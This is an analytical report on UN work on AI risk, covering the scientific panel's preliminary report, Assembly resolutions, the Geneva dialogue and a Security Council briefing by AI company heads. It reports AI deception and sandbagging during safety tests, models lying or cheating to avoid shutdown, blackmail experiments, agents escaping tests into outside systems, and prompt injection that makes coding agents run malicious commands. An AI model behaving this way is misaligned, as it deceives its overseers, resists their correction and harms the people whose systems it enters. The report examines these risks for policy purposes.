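The Panel gives better evidence for the growth of capabilities than for any of the dangers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best models' scores rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent. On FrontierMath, which tests mathematical reasoning, the best result rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The Panel cautions that a model may have memorised published answers, and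 that many tests have become too easy to distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

The length of the tasks that an AI agent can finish alone is more relevant to loss of control. METR, a research organisation, measures this length by the time a human expert would need. The Panel cites METR's finding that, for certain software tasks, it has been doubling every four to seven months. At the slower rate, an agent that can do an eight-hour task today could do a task of about 86 hours, or roughly two working weeks, in two years. At the faster rate, it could do one of 512 hours, or about three months of work. The Panel itself says only that agents will soon complete tasks of days or weeks if the trend continues.

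Agents also contribute to AI research. On RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, they outperform human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rate falls on eight-hour tasks. The Panel treats these results as a minimum because models have improved since. It also says developers reportedly generate 75 per cent of their new code with AI, but its only source is a blog post by Google's chief executive, so the figure may describe only Google. According to the Panel, some forecasters expect this feedback loop, in which AI helps to improve AI, to speed up progress, which would also make loss of control more likely. Türk's request for a limit on recursive self-improvement concerns the same loop.

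### Deception and resistance to shutdown

The Panel defines deception as an AI system systematically misleading people or other agents about its knowledge, plans or capabilities. It reports that researchers increasingly observe this in practice, and that they also find models can often detect when they are being tested, which the Panel calls evaluation awareness.

The combination is a problem for safety tests. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can write a dangerous computer worm. If the model recognises the test, it could deliberately write a bad worm, and the developer would conclude that it lacks the skill. The Panel considers it possible that a model would do this on its own initiative as well as on a person's instructions. The research it cites shows that language models can deliberately underperform, but not that they do so unprompted in real safety tests.

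The report gives less evidence that AI systems resist shutdown. The members write that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions, and that models have lied and cheated, to avoid being shut down. Their only citation for this is a 2024 survey of AI deception by Park and colleagues. They describe no experiment, name no model and give no rate. The survey predates the 2025 blackmail experiments behind one of Türk's examples, and the Panel's reference list does not include those experiments.

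The claim has better support than the Panel gives it, but readers cannot tell how worried to be, because that depends on how often a model resists shutdown and what it was told to do. Resistance in most runs, without any instruction to reach a goal at any cost, would be a reason to stop using the model, while resistance in one run out of a hundred after researchers gave that instruction is only worth watching.

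### Misuse

The Panel has solid evidence on computer security. In spring 2026, new models found many unknown flaws in widely used software. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from between 20 and 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Defenders made those fixes, but an attacker with the same model could have exploited the flaws. Attackers can also target AI agents. By hiding instructions in documents that coding agents read, they got widely used agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

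The Panel writes that AI is progressively lowering the expertise people need to develop and deploy engineered organisms. But it adds that scientists cannot yet determine with confidence how great this danger is, or under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. This gap is important because an engineered pandemic is one of the catastrophes that people who warn about AI mention most often.

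### Loss of control and the limits of safeguards

The Panel writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give agents more freedom to act. It says current oversight does not reliably catch a model that pretends to share its developer's aims, pursues hidden goals or detects that it is being tested. The paragraph containing this argument has no citations. Elsewhere, the Panel says that methods for retaining control remain underdeveloped, but it cites a 2015 paper, which is an old source for a claim about safeguards in 2026. It does not estimate a probability, describe a sequence of events or include loss of control in its list of evidence gaps. The warning may well be right, but it rests largely on the members' expert judgement.

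The Panel offers more evidence that outside checks are weak. Developers design most safety tests themselves, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. Developers also set the thresholds at which they restrict their own models, without a standard test or external verification. The Panel concludes that assurance of safety therefore depends largely on "developer goodwill", and contrasts this with independent testing in the pharmaceutical and aircraft industries.

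Developers can do almost nothing about misuse of a model once they have released it for anyone to download. The Panel judges their control over misuse insufficient even for models that stay on their own servers. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, including laws, codes of ethics and technical standards, but found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

The Panel is supposed to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. It states in a disclaimer that its members broadly agree and that none of them has to endorse every point. It does not say who disagreed or about what. Most of the disagreement it records is among outside researchers. Economists' forecasts, for example, range from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold and wages collapse.

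The Panel mentions no disagreement about loss of control, though there is plenty. According to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists*, the well-known AI researcher Yann LeCun attributes the security incidents of 2026 to engineering failures and sees no existential risk in them. The Panel could have reported such views without taking sides.

### Who said that science cannot guarantee safety

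The most quoted sentence about the report comes from the United Nations' launch press release (2026), not the report itself. The release quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", on its own or through malicious users, as its capabilities increase. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) correctly attributes the words to him, as does Kawamori's UN News article, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*. The UN News article is not reliable on every quotation, however, because it attributes to Ressa the statement that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand", which the press release attributes to the Secretary-General, António Guterres.

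The closest sentence in the report is "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". This is a much smaller claim than Bengio's, because an agent that deletes a file against its user's instructions has violated them even if the user can restore the file from a backup. The 40 members write about "catastrophic outcomes" separately and do not connect the two passages, though a reader could combine them to get something like Bengio's sentence.

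Anyone who cites Bengio's sentence should therefore attribute it to him. It is not a finding of the UN, because the Panel did not adopt it and because, according to the disclaimer, even the report does not represent the views of the United Nations. The sentence about instructions is a finding of the Panel, but not of the UN.

Bengio's sentence also doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is, since it would be true whether the risk were one in ten or one in a million.

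The Panel also did not find that AI poses an existential risk. Co-chair Ressa came closer to saying so in the press release, where she described the risks "to our species" as too high, but this too was her own statement rather than the Panel's.

### What follows for developers

The Panel is not allowed to make recommendations, so it can affect companies only if others act on its evidence. In climate policy, that process took 15 years. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, states adopted a climate convention in 1992, and European Union legislation began to require permits for industrial carbon emissions in 2005.

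A court might use the evidence sooner, because foreseeability matters in many negligence cases and to a state's duty to protect life. If a developer's agent ignores its instructions and does damage, the developer will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen this, now that experts appointed by the General Assembly have publicly described such behaviour. The developer could still reply that the Panel described agents in general and never examined its product.

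In places the Panel nonetheless comes close to making recommendations. Discussing chatbots that harm their users, it writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems. It also wants rules on liability and incident reports to take account of who controls an agent, so that society does not build systems capable of catastrophic harm. Governments can quote these passages in a bill or, if they oppose such rules, complain that the Panel has exceeded its mandate.

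Outside the Panel, Bengio and about 400 other scientists called on 13 October 2026 for an international body to set containment standards for AI with advanced cyber skills and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They also want frontier models to start out isolated from external networks. These are only requests, but they are specific enough for a company to check whether it has complied, unlike a statement that oversight is inadequate.

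The Panel also puts some pressure on companies to share data. It can't require them to, but it can point out what is missing. For example, it notes that no company publishes figures that could be used to work out how many people use AI across all services. It mentions that national statistics offices need more data from developers, and that trusted evaluators need deeper access to closed models. If developers refuse, next year's report will probably note the same gaps. Some developers may accept that because releasing the evidence could embarrass them more.

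### The International AI Safety Report

The Panel's predecessor, the International AI Safety Report, has a narrower subject. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. Bengio chairs this project too. More than 100 experts contributed, advised by a panel nominated by over 30 countries and several international organisations. The report covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on its risks, while the UN Panel also has to cover farming, schools and endangered languages. The report makes no policy recommendations either.

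The February report is more useful than the UN Panel's on loss of control. It defines this as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas. It also records that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and that some consider human extinction a possible outcome. The UN Panel offers neither a definition nor a range of opinion. However, the February report predates both the models that found the old software flaws in the spring and the tests in which agents broke into outside organisations' systems, so its assessment of "current" systems is already out of date.

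The UN Panel's report repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report, so the two do not independently confirm each other. The citations include its remark on developer goodwill and the "evidence dilemma", the problem that policymakers may have to act before the evidence is clear. Two staff members of Türk's office also helped the Panel as rapporteurs. Some of the same people were behind several of the warnings of 2026, so a government counting those warnings cannot treat each one as fully independent.

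### Criticism of the Panel

The most serious doubts about the Panel concern its independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. According to the headline, the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest. The Panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Ukraine said it abstained in February because the expert nominated by Russia had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank.

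The General Assembly had partly anticipated such problems. Resolution 79/325 requires candidates to disclose all their conflicts of interest and members to keep doing so. As experts on mission for the UN, members also promise not to take instructions from any government. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it does not bar members from working on chapters where they have a conflict.

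Britain asked the Panel in February to agree on rules for using evidence and handling differences of opinion, and to publish them. Such rules would help. For example, a rule against relying on trade magazines for medical claims would have kept out the report's praise for a health assistant that reached 93 per cent accuracy in an initial assessment of patients, against 85 per cent for a foreign competitor. The Panel's source is a trade magazine article about a product of Sber, Russia's largest bank, which the state controls. Nothing indicates who proposed the example, and the UN's summary of Ukraine's complaint does not name a bank.

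In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for 134 developing countries, explains why no such panel can avoid politics altogether. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need to be free of political influence to be believed. The limit of two members per nationality is one compromise between these demands. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, yet the two countries supply only a tenth of the members. The Panel loses some expertise as a result, but other governments have more reason to trust it.

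Timing is another weakness. The members first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write, and the report seems rushed. For example, they describe the rise in Firefox's security fixes as 1,000 per cent, although their own figures give at least 1,300 per cent. An annual report is also slow by the standards of AI, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month that this one appeared. The Panel plans to publish briefs between reports. The topics it has announced include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but not loss of control, though the list is open. The first full report is due in 2027.

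Finally, many other bodies do similar work. The UN already has a Scientific Advisory Board, which published a brief on AI deception in March 2026. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* warns that with so many institutions involved, nobody may take responsibility when something goes wrong. The Panel replies that it is the only permanent UN mechanism for regular scientific assessment of AI. It also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Another report on the same risks is useful to their governments if it is the first they had a say in.

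## General Assembly resolutions, the Global Digital Compact and the Geneva dialogue

UN officials can warn of existential risk on their own authority, but a General Assembly text needs the support of governments, which have agreed on much less. In 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI and a Global Digital Compact, both without a vote. Neither mentions extinction, catastrophe or loss of control, and both leave out military AI. In July 2026 governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common safety baselines for frontier models. The meeting ended with a summary by its two co-chairs that does not commit governments to anything.

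### The first resolution on AI

The Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, on 21 March 2024. The United States led the work on it and more than 120 other states co-sponsored it, according to SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. Most of the resolution's eight pages are about using AI to meet the UN's 2030 development goals.

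*UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), the draft that became the UN General Assembly's resolution, uses weaker verbs for companies than for governments. The Assembly "calls upon" member states to help developing countries but only "invites" others to do so. It "encourages the private sector" to obey applicable laws and act in line with the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. This asked nothing new of developers, because companies already had to obey the law and the Guiding Principles had applied to them since 2011.

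Paragraph 5 is stronger. The Assembly calls on states and, "where applicable", other stakeholders to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. This comes close to a red line, but it covers the use of a system, not its training, so a developer could argue that it does not apply to a dangerous model still in the laboratory. The Assembly also does not say who decides which risks are undue.

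The Assembly also encourages states to promote testing of AI systems before deployment and ways for users and third parties to report incidents. A state that did both thoroughly would meet some of the requests Volker Türk made in 2026. But the Assembly adds "where appropriate" and leaves the details to national priorities. It also relies on reports from users and third parties, who would probably learn later than the developer if a system escaped during a test.

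The risks it lists include discrimination, loss of privacy and wider gaps between rich and poor countries. Its closest reference to catastrophe is "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". Yet when the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, introduced the text, she said that AI "poses existential, universal challenges". Her example was deepfakes that damage political debate, so she was using "existential" loosely.

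### How the UN's advisory body dealt with extreme risk

Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023, and its terms of reference included whether to create a new international agency for AI. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society but served in a personal capacity, so their final report is expert advice rather than an agreement between states. The members included James Manyika of Google as co-chair, Mira Murati of OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds research on existential risk.

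*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, says that the body's members had spoken with people who feared division, unemployment "and even extinction". The members did not know whether the hopeful or the dark future was more likely, and chose to concentrate on near-term opportunities and risks. This choice probably made it easier for such a mixed group to agree, but it is harder to justify, because not knowing whether a disaster is likely is a reason to investigate it.

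The members also had the results of a May 2024 poll, in which the office of the UN's technology envoy asked AI experts about 14 kinds of harm. Of the 348 people from 68 countries who replied, 78 per cent were concerned or very concerned about damage to the integrity of information, and 75 per cent about states using AI in armed conflict. Fewer than half were concerned or very concerned about unintended actions by AI systems, a category that included loss of human control over agents.

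This is poor evidence that experts thought loss of control was unimportant. The question covered only the following 18 months, to November 2025, so an expert who expected agents to become dangerous in 2030 could still have answered "not concerned". The organisers also invited people largely through their own networks, so the percentages may not be typical of AI experts in general.

To consider what an agency might look like, the members examined bodies that govern other technologies and risks:

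| Model | What it does | What the advisory body said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspects nuclear activities and helps states use nuclear energy peacefully | Nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to hide, but AI weapons may be neither |
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Pools money, talent and equipment for research | A useful model for sharing resources, but AI needs a more distributed approach |
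| International Civil Aviation Organization | Sets safety standards that national regulators apply | Civilian and military uses are much harder to separate in AI than in aviation |
| Financial Action Task Force | Has states review each other's measures against money-laundering | Shows that pressure on reputations can work without a treaty |

The members did not recommend an AI agency based on any of these models. They wrote that the case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

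They proposed seven lighter measures instead: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network and a fund to build AI capacity in poorer countries, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. None would have power over developers. Participants in the dialogue would share information about serious incidents "voluntarily".

The report suggests possible thresholds at which governments might reconsider creating an agency, including the prospect of "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems", the use of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. The members added that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, a supporter of an agency could have argued that uncontainable systems were now in prospect, and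 an opponent could have replied that better controls would have held them. The members proposed no criterion for settling that disagreement and left any decision to governments.

The report briefly describes a precedent that would suit such incidents well. In 1975 biologists accepted limits on gene-splicing that tied the level of containment to the estimated risk and essentially prohibited some experiments they could not guarantee to contain. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from testing an agent with strong hacking skills until the developer could show that the test environment would contain it. The members mention these limits alongside restrictions on human cloning, which they call the kind of "red line" that AI research may one day need.

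The members also discussed military AI, which the Assembly had excluded. They wrote that AI should not automate decisions to kill, and urged states to complete a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Here too they made only a mild request of companies, writing that industry "should consider mechanisms" to prevent military misuse of its technology.

### The Global Digital Compact

Governments adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader UN declaration (Euronews, 2024). In it, they "call on" technology companies and developers to respect human rights, with due diligence and impact assessments throughout a technology's life cycle. They also ask companies to prevent abuses and give victims access to remedy.

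This wording is firmer than "encourages", and it names developers. It also covers work in their laboratories, because governments define a technology's life cycle as starting before design and including development and testing. A developer that assessed a model's effects on human rights only at its release would therefore not meet the request, but it would break no law unless its own country required the assessment.

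On extreme risk, the governments recognise "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". Delegates could accept this wording whether they feared extinction or thought the fear absurd, because most new technologies carry unknown risks. The Compact also commits governments to ensuring human oversight of technology, without specifying what that requires of an AI agent.

Governments made more precise commitments where they agreed more. They promised to connect the remaining 2.6 billion people to the internet by 2030, and to map and connect every school and hospital. On AI governance, they mainly promised to create the scientific panel and start a dialogue.

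### The Secretary-General's speech in Geneva

That dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, with ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. According to the United Nations (2026), it was meant for discussing international cooperation and sharing best practices. The advisory body had wanted two meetings a year, one of them focused on risks, but the next meeting after Geneva is in May 2027.

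Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities: safety first, then red lines, help for developing countries and transparency. He called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

A common testing method would make results from different countries comparable. Without one, testers in one country might give a model ten attempts to break into a computer network, while testers in another give it a thousand. The model might fail every time in the first country and succeed in the second, and the developer could advertise the reassuring result. A common baseline would define which results make a model too dangerous to release. Guterres did not say who should write the baselines or what should happen to a model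 that failed to meet them.

He was much more specific about children. He proposed a pledge under which no company would deploy a system accessible to children without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. Companies would also have to prevent their AI from generating sexual images of children, and connect children in distress with a human who could help. He also asked major AI companies to publish their carbon, water and land footprints, and to power every data centre with renewable energy by 2030. Outsiders could verify compliance with most of these requests. He proposed nothing as concrete for frontier models, perhaps because governments agree about harm to children but not about loss of control.

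Guterres did not use the words "existential" or "catastrophic" in the speech. He came closest to describing such a risk when he warned that later generations might no longer have the power to decide how people and machines live together. His red lines concerned human rights and the need for humans to make the final decision in justice, health care and policing. They did not cover an agent's escape from a test, the example Türk gave two months later. The dialogue covered only civilian AI, but Guterres also called for a legal ban on "killer robots" because the same models and chips are now used on the battlefield.

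At the opening, Annalena Baerbock, President of the General Assembly, warned about deepfakes. According to Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a reported 99 per cent of deepfakes are sexual. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the scientific panel, also spoke at the opening and said tests had shown that frontier models can deceive people.

### What governments and civil society wanted

The European Union has a binding AI law but did not propose a global one. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola of the European Commission warned against a race to the bottom and mentioned that people could use AI to probe power grids for weaknesses. He said recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of sharing information quickly and preparing across borders. He offered to share Europe's experience of regulation and insisted that the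 scientific panel work free of outside pressure. He made no request to developers and did not mention loss of control.

The United States and China, the two main host states, were moving apart, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* indicates. The United States led the Assembly's first AI resolution in 2024 but voted against the members of the scientific panel in February 2026. China proposed the Assembly's other AI resolution of 2024, on building AI capacity, a priority for many developing countries.

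The clearest request for duties on developers came on 8 July, the day after the dialogue, from a meeting of 180 people organised by civil society groups, universities and UN bodies. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants wanted agreed red lines, "developer obligations regarding controllability", and workable rules on liability and remedy. The published account does not define controllability, and it does not identify who asked for it because the groups met under a rule that protects speakers' anonymity. Presumably a developer would have to show that people can monitor, correct and stop its system. For example, the developer might have to shut an agent down in the middle of a task while an outside tester watches, and repeat the test after every major update.

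The co-chairs of the dialogue took part in this meeting, so they could have heard the request, but too late for governments to discuss it in Geneva. Participants also complained that the UN does not explain how their contributions affect its decisions. In a separate session on red lines, participants urged policymakers to use existing evidence of harm instead of waiting for scientific consensus. That argument works well for a facial recognition system that has already led to wrongful arrests, but it is harder to apply to extinction.

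CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes of the co-chairs' summary as narrowing the AI gap between countries, strengthening capacity and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating internationally. The co-chairs also record calls for investment in computing power, data and skills, so that developing countries can build and govern AI as well as use it. CADE's list does not include common baselines for frontier models, which were part of Guterres's first priority.

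The second dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027. Guterres said in July that he would soon send recommendations for a Global Fund for AI to the Assembly. The fund would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, mainly for countries that lack them, and would not place any duty on frontier developers.

### Why consensus texts are weak on extreme risk

The Assembly can adopt a text without a vote only if no government insists on voting against it, so drafters usually remove whatever a government refuses to accept. A sentence about human extinction is an obvious candidate for removal, because experts disagree about the danger and the sentence could later justify limits on an industry.

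Developing countries have a majority in the Assembly, and many of them have more immediate concerns than existential risk. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence found that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. It also found that seven rich countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, took part in all seven of the non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while most developing countries took part in none. Guterres said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and that public investment in poorer countries' AI capacity was "a rounding error" by comparison. Governments of countries without a frontier developer have little influence over how frontier models are trained, but they may be able to obtain a computing centre or a training programme through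 UN negotiations.

Extreme risk concerns poorer countries too, since extinction would kill everyone. Poorer countries are also well placed to raise some safety problems. According to the Global Network Initiative, speakers at the 8 July meeting pointed out that a model's safeguards are much easier to get around in languages with little training data. If a model refuses to help build a biological weapon when asked in English but agrees when asked in one of those languages, the weapon could harm people in any country.

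Governments' wish to protect their sovereignty also weakens the texts. Resolution 78/265 repeatedly preserves their freedom to regulate in their own way, with phrases such as "in line with their national priorities and circumstances". Excluding military AI protects their armed forces from outside scrutiny. The distinction between civilian and military AI is hard to maintain, because a model that can find flaws in a bank's computers may also be able to find them in a missile system.

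American opposition to global regulation also makes a stronger text harder to adopt now, at least without a vote. It does not explain why the 2024 texts are weak, because it came later, and the United States led the March 2024 resolution.

### Why some people value the texts anyway

The Compact has at least led to institutions. Governments promised a scientific panel and a dialogue in September 2024 and created both in August 2025. By July 2026 the panel had produced a preliminary report and the dialogue had held its first meeting. Delegations from 163 countries attended the meeting, according to CADE, while EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives the number as more than 170. Many of those countries had no part in the smaller groups where rich states discuss AI. Campaigners can also quote the texts to governments, which will find it awkward to explain why they called on developers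 in 2024 to carry out human rights due diligence but do not require it in their own law.

Supporters can also point out that binding rules often start with weaker ones. The advisory body gives the example of chemical weapons, which states began to restrict in 1899 and banned comprehensively in 1993. That took 94 years, which is a discouraging precedent for AI because its abilities change from month to month.

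GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that states usually respond to a new technology with narrow, practical measures to reduce risk, as they did in aviation and nuclear safety, and almost never start with comprehensive rules. For AI, it suggests a standard definition of a critical safety incident, which could include a significant loss of control, and a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting one. This approach may be faster. The Assembly did nearly the opposite in 2024, when it adopted broad principles and left out the most dangerous incidents. Governments could discuss a one-page text containing the definition and deadline in New York in May 2027 without first agreeing on how likely extinction is.

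## The Security Council meeting with AI company heads

On 23 September 2026, the members of the UN Security Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. All four wanted countries to cooperate on frontier AI and companies to disclose serious incidents. The Council, unlike the General Assembly, could have made such a request binding on states, but it adopted nothing. The United States rejected global regulation of AI at the meeting.

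France held the Council's rotating presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* said the key question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day start a war. France argued that AI makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France's concern about misuse is closer than the diplomat's concern about loss of control to the Council's existing work, which has included keeping weapons of mass destruction out of private hands since 2004.

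The 2026 meeting was the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control, as the Center on International Cooperation notes. Britain chaired the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, where experts including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed whether AI was a catastrophic risk or a historic opportunity, according to IET's *UN officials call for AI regulation during Security Council meeting*. The United States convened the second in December 2024. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* records that governments mainly compared approaches to governance, and that Russia objected to the Council treating AI as a separate subject. In September 2025, under South Korea's presidency, members were concerned about military misuse and digital inequality, and disagreed over whether governance should be centralised or national, according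 to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

As the General Assembly's session opened, Bengio's panel published a brief on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. On the day of the Council meeting, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that another OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached non-public files, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

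Global Times reported in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that the two companies were also expected to brief the Council. But Xinhua's Chinese-language report lists only the four other speakers. The Council therefore heard from no company in China, one of the two countries that any global rule would most affect.

### What each briefer asked for

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" and named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

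The summer's incidents support his claim that the danger is "real". Whether it is "imminent" is harder to assess, because that depends on which danger he meant. In February, the International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems were not yet capable of causing a lasting loss of control. Agents have since broken into outside systems, but the known break-ins were reversible.

A reporting system depends on the common definition he requested. Without one, if an agent in training opened a few non-public files on a foreign government's website and did no damage, one developer might report a security incident, while another might fix the fault in its training environment and tell nobody.

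Altman wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are. An OpenAI executive had said beforehand that Altman would also propose benchmarks for companies' safeguards, The Straits Times reported. Altman asked for fast, accurate incident reports and for secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share information about new threats. He told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and that governments accountable to their people should shape them.

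According to Xinhua, Altman also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and keep them safe. This may be the strictest request anyone made at the meeting. It would apply before training, so it would cover a model that might escape during a test. But he didn't say what counts as strong evidence or who would judge it, and the request would change little if developers judged their own evidence.

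Amodei, who spoke by video, said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". This comes close to "existential" in the strict sense, though a risk to humanity need not be a risk of extinction. He was concerned about misuse, especially for biological weapons, and about developers losing control of their models. He made these suggestions:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
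- evaluation and verification systems, so that states can assess frontier models and check whether others keep their commitments
- common global tests for loss of control and misuse, with a system for notifying countries of AI incidents that matter for global security

The proposed ban would add little by itself, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits its member states from developing biological weapons by any method, including AI. But the convention does not require developers to make their models refuse to help, or to let anyone test whether they do. It also has no verification system, so Amodei's second suggestion would arguably do more against biological weapons than his first.

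Delangue said, "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI." The Business Times reports that his company used a Chinese model for its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A model that refuses to analyse malicious code may hinder attackers, but it also hinders engineers trying to stop an attack. A global standard for cyber safeguards would therefore need some way to exempt defenders.

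He suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, records of what an agent did at each step. An outside engineer could then work out how an agent got out of a test instead of relying on the developer's summary. A full trace could also teach other attackers the method, so it would matter who received it. Delangue considered the main danger to be the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that only a few companies or countries have it, and he recommended open-source models to remedy this. He also warned against "fear-based narratives", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

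His remedy conflicts with part of what Amodei wanted. An open model lets more people defend themselves, but nobody can withdraw it after a test shows that it helps with biological weapons.

### Promises to slow down

Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure that each technology it releases is safe. Anthropic would decide for itself how much is necessary, and the promise covers releases but not tests.

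He had made a broader proposal in a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate their pace, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The coordinated slowdown is harder because each company needs to know that the others are slowing down too. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, compares Anthropic's proposals to arms control and expects them to be hard to achieve.

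RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the Security Council meeting produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of AI development.

### Which requests would bind the briefers' own companies

The table assumes that the United States has written each request into its own law, since all three companies are American.

| Request | Made by | Effect on the briefers' companies |
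|---|---|---|
| Ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | Small, unless the law also requires safeguards and tests |
| Test frontier models by common standards | Altman, Amodei | OpenAI and Anthropic would have to run the tests, but neither man said what should follow a failure |
| Let states assess models and verify commitments | Amodei | OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have to give outsiders access |
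| Report or disclose serious incidents | All four briefers | Immediate, because agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems |
| Share full agent traces | Delangue | Large for OpenAI and Anthropic, probably smaller for Hugging Face |
| Build no system without strong evidence of safety | Altman | Potentially very large, depending on who judges the evidence |

Most of the requests would therefore bind the companies whose heads made them. However, they concern information rather than decisions, so a developer could run every test, report every incident and still release the model.

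### Whether the companies want rules that favour them

Companies sometimes ask for regulation because it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. If the required tests cost $20 million per model, OpenAI could easily pay, but a start-up might have to give up. Large companies would also have the most experts available to write the standards, and could propose tests that their own models already pass. A general slowdown would help whoever is ahead when it begins. Global Times made a similar objection to Amodei's essay.

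A threshold that limits the rules to models trained with a very large amount of computing power can deal with much of the cost problem, because a start-up that cannot afford the tests probably cannot afford to train such a model either. But it would not prevent the leading companies from writing standards that suit them.

A more cynical explanation is that American companies could ask the Council for strict rules without much risk of having to obey them, because Donald Trump had rejected any global scheme the day before. Their requests at home are a better test of their sincerity, because a law could pass there. In June, Amodei called for compulsory third-party testing and for government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Such a law would bind Anthropic and could cost it a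 great deal. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

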